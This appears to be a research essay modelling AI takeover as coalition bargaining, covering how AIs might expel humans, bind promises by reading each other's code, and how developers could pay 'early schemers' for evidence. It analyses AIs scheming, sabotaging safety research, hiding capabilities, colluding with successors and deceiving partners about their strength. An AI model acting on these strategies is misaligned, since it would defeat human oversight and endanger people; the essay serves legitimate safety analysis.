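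The AI would turn down a larger transfer. With 3.5 more units, it would have 8.5 and humans 6.5, and humans could then safely join the two weaker AIs and expel it. The two weaker AIs would also have good reason to revolt before the transfer was complete, because afterward one would be expelled and the other's share would fall from 25% to 17%. Still, the example shows that a transfer can work where a promise fails. Egorov and Sonin describe a similar argument about democracy, in which a ruling elite that cannot commit to better policies extends the vote instead.

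The division of power among the AIs matters as much as how much they have in total. AIs with 2, 4 and 7 units have slightly more power in total than AIs with 3, 4 and 5, yet they leave humans in the ruling coalition, as in the paper's second example. When there are three AIs and humans are stronger than any one of them but weaker than all three together, humans are in the ruling coalition if the strongest AI has more power than the other two combined, because those two then need protection from it. Otherwise the AIs are safe with each other and humans are excluded.

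A higher α also helps humans. If a coalition needs more than 60% of the power to expel anyone, the three AIs with 12 of the 22 units can no longer win. The lasting coalition is instead humans and the two weakest AIs, which have 3 and 4 units. Humans cannot later expel these AIs, because humans hold only 10 of the coalition's 17 units, just under 59%. Strong defences could therefore make human promises believable as well as making a revolt harder, provided the defences also protected AIs from humans.

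All of this treats humanity as one player. If humanity were divided into two rival blocs with 5.5 and 4.5 units, the weaker bloc would form the ruling coalition with the AIs that have 3 and 4 units, and they would expel the stronger bloc and the strongest AI. Carlsmith asks why AIs would side with each other rather than with some group of humans. Here two of the AIs would side with a group of humans, but the other humans would still lose.

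### Juntas and impatience

In the basic model, players care only about the final division of the prize. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2009) dropped that assumption in a follow-up, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*, to explain why some groups that seize power together go on sharing it while others end with one man in charge. In their model, patient members keep sharing power because each sees that it could be expelled next, while short-sighted members expel colleagues for the quick gain until only one is left.

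In one example, a junta's three members have powers 3, 4 and 5 and divide a new prize every year in proportion to power. If the two weaker members expel the strongest, the weakest member's share rises from 25% to 43%, but a year later its partner expels it, and it gets nothing from then on. It does better by refusing if it values next year's prize at more than about 42% of this year's. If it expects its partner to wait three years before expelling it, refusing is better only if that figure is more than about 75%.

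Most political leaders are probably patient enough for the one-year case, though perhaps not for the three-year one. It is much less clear how patient an AI would be. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within a few months would have little reason to care about a purge next year, even if it cared a great deal about power in the meantime.

Short-sighted AIs would be easier for humans to recruit, because an AI with 5 units would get a third of the prize in a pair with humans and would not worry about what came next. But they would also be easier for other AIs to recruit into a revolt. Impatience mainly makes every coalition less stable, including one that humans have joined.

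### Where AIs would differ from a political elite

Egorov and Sonin warn that such games are convenient simplifications, and that a real dictatorship also consists of institutions, organisations and social ties. A group of AIs would differ from the model in further ways, several of which change the result.

Everyone in the model knows everyone else's power, but an AI might be able to hide some of what it can do. In the society with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the player with 7 units gets a third of the prize. If it could pass for a player with 5.9, the two weaker players would think they were safe with it and would help it expel the strongest. It would then reveal its true strength, expel them both and rule alone. Players who know this can happen have reason to distrust anyone who claims to be weak. Humans would have the same difficulty convincing AIs that they had given up power.

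The model also holds power fixed, while AIs might gain power by winning. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, shows that the accumulation of power and the rule for sharing the prize both affect which coalitions last. If the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units seized the humans' 10 units and divided them in proportion to their own strength, the balance between them would not change and the coalition would survive. If the strongest AI got all 10, it would have 15 units against the others' 7 and could expel them. The other two might foresee this and refuse to revolt unless they could secure their share.

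The sharing rule matters too. If the members split the prize equally, an AI would no longer care how strong its partners were, as long as they could not expel it. With humans at 4.5 units, all four three-member coalitions would give each member a third. Humans belong to three of the four, but the model would not guarantee that one of those three formed.

In the model, the stronger side always wins a fight, so a coalition with 12 units of power always beats a player with 10. Fighting also carries almost no penalty. Acemoglu and colleagues include only a tiny one for each round of expulsions, so that players avoid needless rounds. But if a side's chance of winning were equal to its share of power, the three AIs would win only 55% of the time. The weakest would expect 55% of a quarter of the prize, or about 14%, which is the same as it would get if all four players shared the prize in peace.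 Any penalty for fighting would then make peace the better choice for every AI.

Even if the AIs were sure to win, they would prefer to share with humans if a revolt destroyed more than 45% of the prize. The destruction from a fight, which creates Fearon's bargaining range, can also make a human promise credible. Humans who ruled with the AI that has 5 units would get two thirds of the prize, and they could take all of it by expelling the AI. But if expelling it destroyed more than a third of the prize, they would end up with less than if they had kept their promise.

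The model assumes that expelled players never return, which fits an executed rival better than an AI with hidden copies. Egorov and Sonin point out that the standard approach to political change ignores how a regime reached its current state, although this matters a great deal when violent comebacks are possible. They also cite research finding that many real autocracies have a balance among factions unable to defeat one another, rather than a winner who takes everything. If an expelled partner can come back, a player gains less by expelling it, and even a coalition of two may last. Two AIs could then trust each other more, but so could humans and one AI.

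Copying departs most from the model, because the model's list of players is fixed. Suppose the AI with 5 units makes a copy of itself with 4.5, while the other AIs have 3 and 4 and humans have 10. If the copy wants power only for itself, there are five players. The AI with 4 units, the AI with 5 and its copy then form the ruling coalition, with 13.5 of the 26.5 units, and expel humans and the weakest AI. If the AI and its copy instead act as a faction, their 9.5 units outweigh the other two AIs combined, so neither of those AIs would join them without humans, because the faction could then expel them. The ruling coalition becomes the faction, humans and the AI with 3 units, and humans keep 44% of the prize. So AIs that cooperate fully with their own copies can be better for humans than selfish ones, at least when the other AIs are weak enough to be at risk of expulsion by the faction.

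## Bargaining among AIs that can make binding promises

In the society with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest player gets nothing if promises don't bind, because the other three expel it. If promises do bind, it may rule with one other player. The political scientist William Riker argued in the 1960s that rational players form only minimum winning coalitions, which are no stronger than they need to be, if they compete for a fixed prize, have perfect information and can pay one another. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle* states his principle for messier situations, in which people form a coalition only as large as they believe will ensure victory.

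The four players have 23 units of power between them, so the lightest winning coalition is the pair with 2 and 10. If the two divide the prize in proportion to their power, the stronger gets 83% and the weaker 17%. If either instead joined the players with 4 and 7, it would get less: 48% for the stronger or 15% for the weaker. The pair could not last without binding promises, but if the stronger partner binds itself not to expel the weaker, the weaker no longer needs a third member for protection.

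A real revolt might be larger than this, because AIs unsure of their strength would have reason to recruit spare members. The weakest player might also get less than 17%. The players with 4 and 7 units get nothing if the pair forms, so either would accept a smaller share to take the weakest player's place.

### The price of a partner

How low that share can go depends on what each player expects to get if it refuses. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a committee dividing a prize. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division and the committee votes on it. If the proposal gets enough votes, it takes effect and nobody can reopen it, so the deal is binding. If it fails, the next proposer is again chosen at random, but the delay multiplies the value of the prize by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

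Suppose there are n members, each equally likely to propose, and a proposal needs q votes, including the proposer's own. Before chance picks a proposer, all the members are in the same position, so each expects 1/n of the prize. A member who votes no can expect 1/n in the next round, which is worth δ/n now. It will therefore accept any offer of at least δ/n. The proposer buys the q − 1 votes it needs at this price, offers the other members nothing, and keeps:

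1 − (q − 1)δ/n

With five perfectly patient players (δ = 1) and majority rule, the proposer needs two partners. Each partner gets 0.2, the proposer keeps 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the other two players get nothing. If δ is 0.8, each partner's share falls to 0.16 and the proposer keeps 0.68.

Partners accept small shares because the proposer can replace them. Four AIs are candidates for two places, so one that held out for 0.3 would lose its place to another that accepted 0.2. If the proposal needed all five votes, each partner would still get 0.2, but the proposer would have to give that share to four partners instead of two and would keep only 0.2 itself. The leader of a revolt therefore gains much less if the revolt needs every AI than if it needs only some of them.

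The calculation assumes that players ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without this assumption, almost any division can be an equilibrium if there are enough players and they are patient enough, because they can punish one another for past behaviour. The simple formula therefore might not apply to AIs that remember who betrayed whom.

People also bargain less ruthlessly than the model predicts. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found in a laboratory test of the model that proposers got more than their partners. But *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of such studies, reports that proposers' shares were much smaller than the theory predicts, even after people had played many times. Communication brought the results closer to the theory. In one experiment in the survey, members of five-person committees could send one another private messages before a proposal. They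 competed for a place in the coalition by telling the proposer how little they would accept. The proposer chose those who would accept the least, and proposers' shares rose significantly. When every vote was necessary, the members talked about fairness instead, and the divisions became more equal.

### Humans among the bidders

We can try the same reasoning on the earlier case in which humans have 10 units of power and three AIs have 3, 4 and 5. Without binding promises, the AIs expelled the humans. Now suppose all four can make binding promises, are perfectly patient and equally likely to make the next proposal.

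Humans need only one AI for a majority, while an AI needs either humans or both of the other AIs. If humans demanded a larger share of the prize than two AIs combined, no AI would choose them, and if they demanded less, every AI would. Bargaining therefore pushes the humans' share toward that of two AIs combined. Since the four shares add up to the whole prize, humans demand 40% and each AI demands 20%.

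If humans propose, they give one AI 20% and keep 80%. If an AI proposes, it keeps 60% and gives the remaining 40% either to humans or to the other two AIs. It must choose humans two times out of three for these shares to hold. Humans then belong to the ruling coalition three quarters of the time and get 40% on average, whereas before they got nothing.

Humans need not offer the AI with 5 units more than the AI with 3, because either one gives them a majority. In a similar model with unequal voting weights, Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) find that lighter voters are typically perfect substitutes for heavier ones. Here two AIs can substitute for humans, and any AI can substitute for any other.

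Humans also need to be able to make offers. If they could only vote on the AIs' proposals, voting no would only lead to another proposal from an AI. If the humans were even slightly impatient, the smallest offer they would accept would then fall to zero.

Humans do much worse if only the AIs can bind themselves. The AIs can't rely on a human promise, so any AI that proposes a deal has to win over both other AIs, and each AI expects a third of the prize, compared with 20% when human promises bind. The AIs as a group therefore have reason to prefer that humans remain unable to make binding promises, although any one of them might gain by accepting a human offer.

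### Agents that read each other's code

Computer programs can bind themselves in a way people can't, because one program can read another before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have agreed to share what they seize, and each can keep the deal or betray the other. The payoffs below follow *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), in which betrayal gains a player 1 unit and makes the other lose 2 units. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

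| | B keeps the deal | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A betrays | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 by betraying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore betray and get 1, although both would prefer 2.

Suppose each AI submits a program that keeps the deal if the other program is an exact copy of itself and betrays otherwise. The two programs match, so both keep the deal and get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program betrays it, and B gets at most 1. Neither AI can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

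A's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it betrays B if B adds even a harmless comment to its code. Two later approaches avoid this problem.

In the first, each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs of this kind that cooperate without having identical code and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. When two of them meet, the reasoning seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. Under the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. A proof therefore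 exists, and programs that search for long enough find it.

The second approach uses simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. The chance of cooperating outright keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that chance is 5%, an opponent that always betrays gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, or 1.1 on average, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. But if such a program had to simulate two partners, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Methods that work for a pair of AIs may therefore fail for a coalition of three.

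### Almost any deal can hold

Tennenholtz also proves that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could still get if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs carry out the agreed plan, and if one player submits a different program, the other programs punish that player.

The theorem covers only players who deviate alone. Two members of a three-AI coalition might still switch programs together and expel the third, which is the kind of betrayal the coalition would need to prevent.

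It also leaves open which deal the players will reach. In the prisoner's dilemma above, A could always cooperate while B betrays A 40% of the time. A would then get 1.2 and B 2.4. This is worse for A than an even deal but better than mutual betrayal, so a program equilibrium can support it. It can also support the reverse, with 2.4 for A. If A submits a program that accepts only one of these deals and B submits a program that accepts only the other, the programs don't match and both players get 1, the same as they would without binding promises.

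### How two capable agents can lock in a clash

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts from program equilibrium but lets the agents choose their commitments at different times and in stages. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs. The model has two AIs, Alice and Bob, who want the same resource. By time T, they have divided it. T is the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to.

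Before T, each AI can do three things, in any order and more than once:

1. It can commit to limits on the program it will use, and try to prove to the other AI that it has done so. The commitment can be partial. Alice might rule out accepting less than 50% but leave everything else open, or hand the bargaining to a successor that reasons in a certain way.
2. It can open or close an information channel, such as a server trusted by both sides, through which it would learn what the other has committed to.
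3. It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make and check commitments.

After T, the programs do the bargaining. Each specifies a demand and a fallback plan in case bargaining fails, such as leaving the resource alone or going to war. The AIs split the resource according to the demands unless these add up to more than the whole, in which case each AI carries out its fallback plan.

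A program can make its demand depend on the other program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50% and fights if Bob's program disagrees. It gets 100% against a program that always backs down, gets 50% against one that insists on exactly half, and fights one that insists on 70%.

To discourage threats, an AI might avoid learning what others have committed to. Suppose Bob would commit to demanding 80% only because he expects Alice to see the commitment and give way. If Alice can't see it, Bob has less reason to make it. She might stay uninformed until she can commit to a better program of her own. The danger is that Bob may do the same, and then neither knows what the other has done.

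A delay in verifying commitments can be enough to cause conflict. The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If it takes time for one to verify what the other has done, both may commit to the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

Waiting to see the other side's demand would prevent this clash, but an AI that waits can expect a worse deal. Suppose Bob's program demands 70% from any opponent that looked at it before committing. If Alice looks, she gets 30%. If she commits to 50% without looking, she gets 50% if Bob's demand is compatible with hers. If it isn't, they go to war, which leaves her with the equivalent of 10%. She expects to do better by not looking if she thinks the chance of compatible demands is above one half. Bob can reason the same way, so two AIs that both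 make sensible bets will sometimes end up at war.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may have reason to commit before it knows what the other will do. If it guesses wrong, it can end up bound to a strategy it would rather change.

The model is a framework for thinking about such situations and does not estimate how often they would end in conflict. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information, which rules out some of Fearon's causes of war. It also includes only two agents, so no third party can make either a better offer.

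### Making conflict less costly

AIs that can't always avoid incompatible demands might still make the resulting conflict less destructive. DiGiovanni's agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave them all better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two AIs could agree that if their demands clash, they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose a real war would destroy 40 of the 100 contested units, and each AI has an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 30 units from a real war and 50 from a simulated one.

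Another example is a surrogate goal. An AI designs its successor to care slightly more about some new thing than about what the AI originally valued, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten the new thing. Carrying out the threat would then do little damage to what the AI originally valued.

Such agreements can encourage higher demands. If a clash would do less damage, an AI may demand 80 units where it would otherwise have demanded 60. The other AI will want assurance that its willingness to take part won't lead to such increases. The two may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt and have to bargain over that too.

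Peace between AIs has mixed effects for humans. It avoids a war that could kill many people. But if AIs expected to settle their disputes with little loss after a takeover, each would value a place in the coalition more, and humans would have to offer more to win one over.

### Whether AIs would be better at binding themselves

Advanced AIs might be able to check each other's decision-making directly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the example of verifying source code. An AI might also commit to a promise by using a subagent bound to instructions that others can audit, or by having itself retrained to want to keep the promise. People can't rewrite their own motives or let others inspect their minds, so they depend on things like contracts and reputations.

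The theory may not apply to real AIs. Its programs are a few lines long, while a modern AI is a neural network with a huge number of numerical settings, and another AI could have a copy of those settings without knowing what the network will do. An AI could also show its partner one version of itself and run another, or keep a second copy that had made no promise. If its developers can retrain it or shut it down, it may be unable to keep a promise that it intends to keep. DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs can read each other's source code or finely modify themselves, but he lists tools for checking commitments among the things that they might develop.

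Partial knowledge of another AI may still be useful. For example, an AI might be able to question another AI without seeing its internal workings, or might know only that both come from the same company. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only a belief about what their opponent's program is. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain, and also increased cooperation in a simulation where more successful programs became more common over time. The researchers suggest that limiting what AIs can know about one another could help prevent collusion.

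If AIs can check each other's commitments before humans can make credible promises to AIs, humans face the case in which three AIs share the prize and leave humans out. Until AIs can check each other's commitments, a coalition among them would have the same difficulties as a junta.

Better commitment devices could also make AIs more aggressive, because a threat is more tempting if the other side can see that it is real. An AI that could prove it would never accept less than 80% would have more reason to demand 80%.

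### Why skill at bargaining is not enough

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that even very intelligent AIs might not overcome these difficulties, because two of them have little to do with skill.

One problem is that several deals may be better for both sides than conflict, while each side prefers a different one. The article's example is a couple who would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Being cleverer wouldn't settle which concert to choose. AIs can likewise favor different fairness rules. Suppose the AIs with 3, 4 and 5 units of power plan a revolt. The weakest thinks shares should be equal and demands 33%. The other two think shares should be proportional to power and demand 33% and 42%. Each demand follows a reasonable principle, but together they add up to 108%.

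The other difficulty is that equally rational agents can start from different beliefs. One may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. Past behaviour may not settle the disagreement, because it can fit several predictions of what the other agent would do in a new situation.

An AI might refuse a poor offer even if accepting it would be better than war. It might have committed itself in advance to refusing unfair offers so that others could not exploit it, or training might have given it a habit of refusing them. In some cases the AIs might be able to fight a limited war and then resume talks, but very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule this out.

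The AIs could also try to agree on a rule for choosing between deals. But each rule would favour one side, so they would face the same problem when bargaining over the rule. The article grants that many advanced AIs might be reasonable enough to find principles they could all accept, and argues only that nothing guarantees this.

Human societies differ in what they regard as an acceptable offer. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. The article uses this as an analogy for AIs that different developers train separately. Such AIs may learn incompatible ideas of a fair deal, whereas AIs trained together are more likely to have learned to agree. A revolt by AIs from several companies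 would therefore be more likely to break down over how to divide the gains than one by AIs from a single company. But even two AIs trained in the same way can end up with incompatible bargaining rules, because training starts from random settings.

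## An offer to one AI that expects more capable successors

The members of Baron and Ferejohn's committee are all present from the start and can bargain with one another, but an AI in use today may have to account for a more capable successor that its developers are planning and have not yet built. If the successor might take over, the earlier AI could help it and hope for a share of the gains, or help humans prevent the takeover and ask them for a share instead.

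In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris propose that humans offer the earlier AI a deal. They define an early schemer as a misaligned AI that works covertly against its developers but is too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. They argue that if powerful AIs turn out to be schemers, weaker ones probably schemed before them, but they don't try to show that early schemers will exist.

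They illustrate the idea with a story set in 2028. An AI called CoCo-Q has automated software engineering at a leading company. It would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it or change its goals. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all the company's AI research. This eventually leads to a takeover. The authors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented CoCo-R's deployment, because the company would have learned that CoCo-Q was misaligned and would have got better safety work out of it.

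### What humans would buy

Humans would mainly want evidence. The AI could show them abilities it had been hiding, security holes it had found, or the secret signals its copies use to coordinate. It could also stop sabotaging safety research, give honest advice and promise not to try to take over the company.

Some of these things are much easier to check than others. If an AI has failed a task for months and then suddenly does it well, humans can see that it was holding back. They would find it harder to tell whether it was doing its best on safety research, since they want its help partly because they can't do that research themselves. A promise never to attempt a takeover is even harder to check, because the AI could keep one security hole secret to use later.

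Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood, argued in the comments on the proposal that more of the benefit would come from the evidence an AI's confession provides than the post suggests. If an AI that everyone trusted admitted it had been looking for ways to take over, companies might slow down and spend far more on safety. They might also be too frightened to keep using the AI widely, and so get less work from it. Another commenter pointed out that the AI might be unable to prove to sceptics that its confession was true, and suggested paying something for the admission and more for convincing evidence.

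Some readers compared the idea to paying ransoms. Refusing to pay ransoms removes the motive for kidnapping, but an AI that is already misaligned does not become less so when humans refuse to deal with it. The comparison fits better if the payment rewards bad behaviour. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026), for example, imagines an offer of $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which an AI might take as a reason to scheme and keep evidence of it.

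### How they would pay

The law does not treat AIs as persons, so an AI could not enforce a contract by itself. Stastny and colleagues suggest that the company donate money to a foundation, earmarked for the AI. The foundation's trustees would have to represent the AI's interests without breaking the law or endangering humanity. The AI would then need to trust the foundation more than the company. The AI could spend the money on computing power to work out what it wants, give it to a cause it favours, or leave it invested. *Agenda*, which sketches the infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs, notes that we currently lack what such deals would need.

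A third party would hold most of the money in escrow until humans could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. That might be years later, after very advanced AI had arrived and the world was stable again. By then, humans might have tools to read the early AI's motives from stored copies and records, and to find out whether it had held back ideas or sabotaged its work. An earlier memo, *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, also favours paying afterwards, when checking should take very few resources and humans could afford enormous rewards.

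Late payment appeals only to an AI that cares about the distant future. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes schemers as having goals that extend beyond the episode, which is roughly the period whose results training directly rewards or punishes. If a company trains an AI to collect gold coins within ten minutes, the AI might end up wanting coins within ten minutes or coins for all time. Only an AI that wanted coins for all time would care about a fund that pays out in twenty years, and it would also have more reason to scheme. If an AI is impatient but still worth dealing with, the foundation could release part of the money early, once humans had confirmed that the AI had been useful.

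The AI would also have to remember the deal, since a language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last. The authors would prefer to solve this by training the AI on documents that describe what it agreed to. They think an AI that could coordinate sabotage across many conversations could probably keep a deal across them too.

### Why a successor is a poor partner

The early AI could instead help its successor, for example by writing insecure software or not reporting the successor's misbehaviour. This benefits the early AI only if the successor, or an AI that comes after it, takes over and uses its power in a way the early AI likes.

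The successor might happen to share the early AI's goals. Stastny and colleagues think this is unlikely if many goals would produce equally good behaviour in training, and humans could make it less likely by changing the training data between generations. A commenter objected that the first AI's existence shows that training can produce its goals, which makes them more likely to appear again. Another replied that this depends on the goal. An AI that wants to conquer the universe might well expect its successor to want the same, but one that wants chimpanzees to have six fingers on one hand probably would not.

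If both AIs wanted only power, they would be rivals, and the early AI would gain nothing when its successor won. The paper makes this point about selfish AIs in general.

The early AI could instead try to shape the successor's goals, since companies increasingly use AIs to help train other AIs. But it would have to do this in secret, and its own developers had failed to shape its goals even while working openly. It also might not know what goals to give the successor if it had not had time to work out its own.

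The early AI could also hope that a successor with different goals would reward it out of gratitude or self-interest. But the two cannot agree on terms beforehand, and after a takeover the successor would no longer need the early AI's help. The paper compares the early AI to someone who betrays a besieged city hoping the conquering army will reward him, which has had mixed results historically. It also considers a more exotic trade, in which the AI cooperates with other early schemers that have different values but face the same decision, because it takes its own choice as evidence of what they will choose. This depends on controversial philosophical assumptions that an early AI might not accept.

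### What the offer would have to be worth

Stastny and colleagues give an invented set of probabilities to show how much both sides could gain.

| | Humans dominate | Early AI dominates | Later AI dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI cooperates with humans | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Early AI sabotages their efforts | 50% | 1% | 49% |

The early AI gives up a 1% chance of control, while humans' chance rises from 50% to 90%. If the AI values power linearly and trusts humans completely, it should accept any share of the future above about 1.1%, because a 90% chance of getting 1.1% is worth slightly less than a 1% chance of getting it all. Humans would gain by giving the AI any share below about 44%, because a 90% chance of keeping 56% of the future is worth about as much as a 50% chance of keeping it all.

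Now suppose the later AI has a 40% chance of control without a deal, the early AI still has 1%, and humans have the other 59%. A deal cuts the total takeover risk to 10%. Humans promise the early AI a share s in return, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will keep the promise. The deal is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × s to the early AI. It accepts if this is more than 0.01, so s must be above about 2.2%.

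If humans intend to pay, they expect to keep 0.9 × (1 − s). They gain if this is more than 0.59, which means s must be below about 34%. Any share between 2.2% and 34% is better for both sides than no deal.

The range is wide because the deal takes some chance of control from the later AI. Humans and the early AI together have a 60% chance of control without the deal and 90% with it, so they have 30 extra percentage points to divide. If all AIs formed a single faction, there would be no third player, and any power the faction gained would come from humans. If both sides valued power linearly, they would then have nothing to gain from a deal unless a fight would destroy something.

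The limits move as follows if one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Lowest share the AI accepts | Highest share humans would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.2% | 34% |
| The AI sees only a 10% chance of payment | 11% | 34% |
| The deal cuts takeover risk to 35% instead of 10% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| The successor has a 25% chance of sharing the AI's goals | 19% | 34% |
| The AI has a 20% chance of control, and humans 40% | 44% | 56% |

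The last row shows why the paper concentrates on weak AIs. A deal with the stronger AI could still benefit both sides, but humans would have to promise it almost half of the future and persuade it that they meant to keep that promise. The paper warns that implausibly large offers can reduce credibility.

### A rival offer from the successor

*Scheming AIs* considers the possibility that AIs with different goals would help one another because they expected to share the gains from a takeover. In one example, which goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could agree to divide whatever they seize.

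In the example, sabotage by the early AI raises the successor's chance of control from 10% to 40%, so the successor would gain as long as it gave the early AI less than three quarters of the power it won. At that limit, the early AI's share would be worth 30 units of power, on a scale where the whole future is 100, and its own 1% chance of control would add one more. Humans could also offer up to 31 units, because sabotage would lower their chance of control from 90% to 59%.

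The two best offers are therefore equal if the AI trusts both sides completely, so its choice depends on whom it trusts more. If there is a 50% chance that humans will keep their promise, their best offer is worth 15.5 units. The successor's best offer would be worth the same if the AI thought there was a 48% chance that the successor would share its winnings. Agents that want only power could also make this bargain, since it doesn't require them to care about each other.

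Humans already exist, so they can negotiate with the early AI, put money in a foundation and write down what they owe before the successor arrives. Stastny and colleagues call this a massive asymmetric advantage. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* finds it plausible that advanced AIs could cooperate by reasoning in similar ways or by inspecting each other's code, but the early AI cannot inspect its successor's code before that code exists.

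The advantage shrinks once both AIs are running. A company might use the older AI to monitor the newer one, which would give the two AIs a chance to make a deal. The humans' offer would therefore be worth most before the successor was ready.

### Payment in power

This kind of offer suits a power-only agent poorly, because the agent wants lasting influence, which is what humans would be least willing to give. Stastny and colleagues list several AIs that humans could satisfy while giving up little, including one that cares about its own well-being in some easily satisfied sense, one that cares about animal welfare, and one that wants paperclips but doesn't much mind how many.

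The foundation would let the AI spend its money on anything harmless, but the trustees' right to refuse requests would limit the AI's power. If the AI valued a restricted unit of power half as much as an unrestricted one, the lowest share it would accept would double to 4.4%.

Giving the AI unrestricted power is more dangerous. Suppose humans give it 5% of the future with no conditions, and this gives it a 10% chance of later seizing the rest. The humans' expected share falls from 85.5 units to 77, which is well above the 59 they expect without a deal. If the chance were above about 31%, they would be better off without a deal. The same 10% chance nearly triples the value of the payment to the AI, so an AI that wants only power would press for the freedoms that worry humans most. For example, it might ask to run many more copies of itself inside the company rather than receive a larger sum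 in escrow.

Escrow makes more sense here than it would for an AI with modest wants. If the AI receives its share of power only after the world is stable, that share is less likely to help it take over. A patient agent loses little by waiting, though it has to trust humans for longer.

Diminishing returns would lead the AI to accept a much smaller offer. If the AI values power at the square root of the number of units it holds, a 1% chance of all 100 units is worth 0.1. A promise of s units is worth 0.45 × √s, so the AI accepts anything above about 0.05 units, or one two-thousandth of the future. Diminishing returns increased the offer needed in the earlier example of an AI with a 60% chance of success in a revolt and 50% trust in humans, but they reduce it here because the takeover is much riskier than the promise.

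An agent that wants supremacy would refuse every share, however large, and keep its 1% chance.

A commenter on the proposal suggested that humans could save money by paying each kind of AI only what it needed, but every AI would then have a reason to claim expensive tastes. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and humans might have to wait for better tools to check such claims. Under this scheme, humans would also pay a ruthless AI more than a considerate one for the same help.

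### Who can make the promise

Nobody alive can give an AI 2.2% of the future. Humanity would gain from the deal, but the people negotiating it would probably work for a single company. They could offer the company's money, shares and computers, and perhaps a say in how the company used copies of the AI. An outside research group could offer even less, since it could not stop the company from retraining or deleting the AI.

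Suppose a company expects to have 5% of all power after the transition to advanced AI and offers the early AI a tenth of that. The offer is 0.5% of all power, which is less than a quarter of the minimum the AI with linear values would accept but ten times what the AI with diminishing returns would need. A company acting alone might therefore get help only from AIs with fairly modest wants.

The company would also bear the whole cost of a deal that benefits everyone. A government could pay more and bind more people, but it might object strongly to a private company negotiating with a hostile AI, and getting its support would take time.

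An AI can be so weak that its developers can control it without a deal, or so strong that they can't offer enough for it to accept one. The period between the two could be short if AI capabilities rose very quickly. Even during that period, the AI might have little to offer if humans already had good evidence of misalignment or could get the same work from an AI they trusted.

### Promises that neither side can check

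The developers control almost everything an AI sees. They can invent a foundation, forge emails from its trustees and train the AI to believe both are real. Alexa Pan, who studies dealmaking at Redwood, told Transformer that developers have an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, so AIs will be wary. Many safety tests already put AIs in invented situations without telling them.

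In the main example, a deal is possible even if the AI strongly doubts that humans will pay. Humans can afford to pay up to 31 units and the AI needs an expected payment of only one, so the AI must believe the chance of payment is more than about 3.2%. If the deal cut takeover risk only from 41% to 39%, humans could afford to pay just 2 units, and the AI would need at least a 50% chance of payment.

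A capable AI might have some reason to trust an offer. If it did AI research for the company, it would need accurate knowledge of the field, including how well developers can plant false beliefs in AIs. It could then judge whether the evidence for the offer would have been harder to fake than to produce honestly. If humans could deceive an AI about everything, it couldn't protect its interests anyway, so it might as well act as if it can trust some of what it sees. This reasoning would reassure an AI less if developers kept getting better at planting false beliefs.

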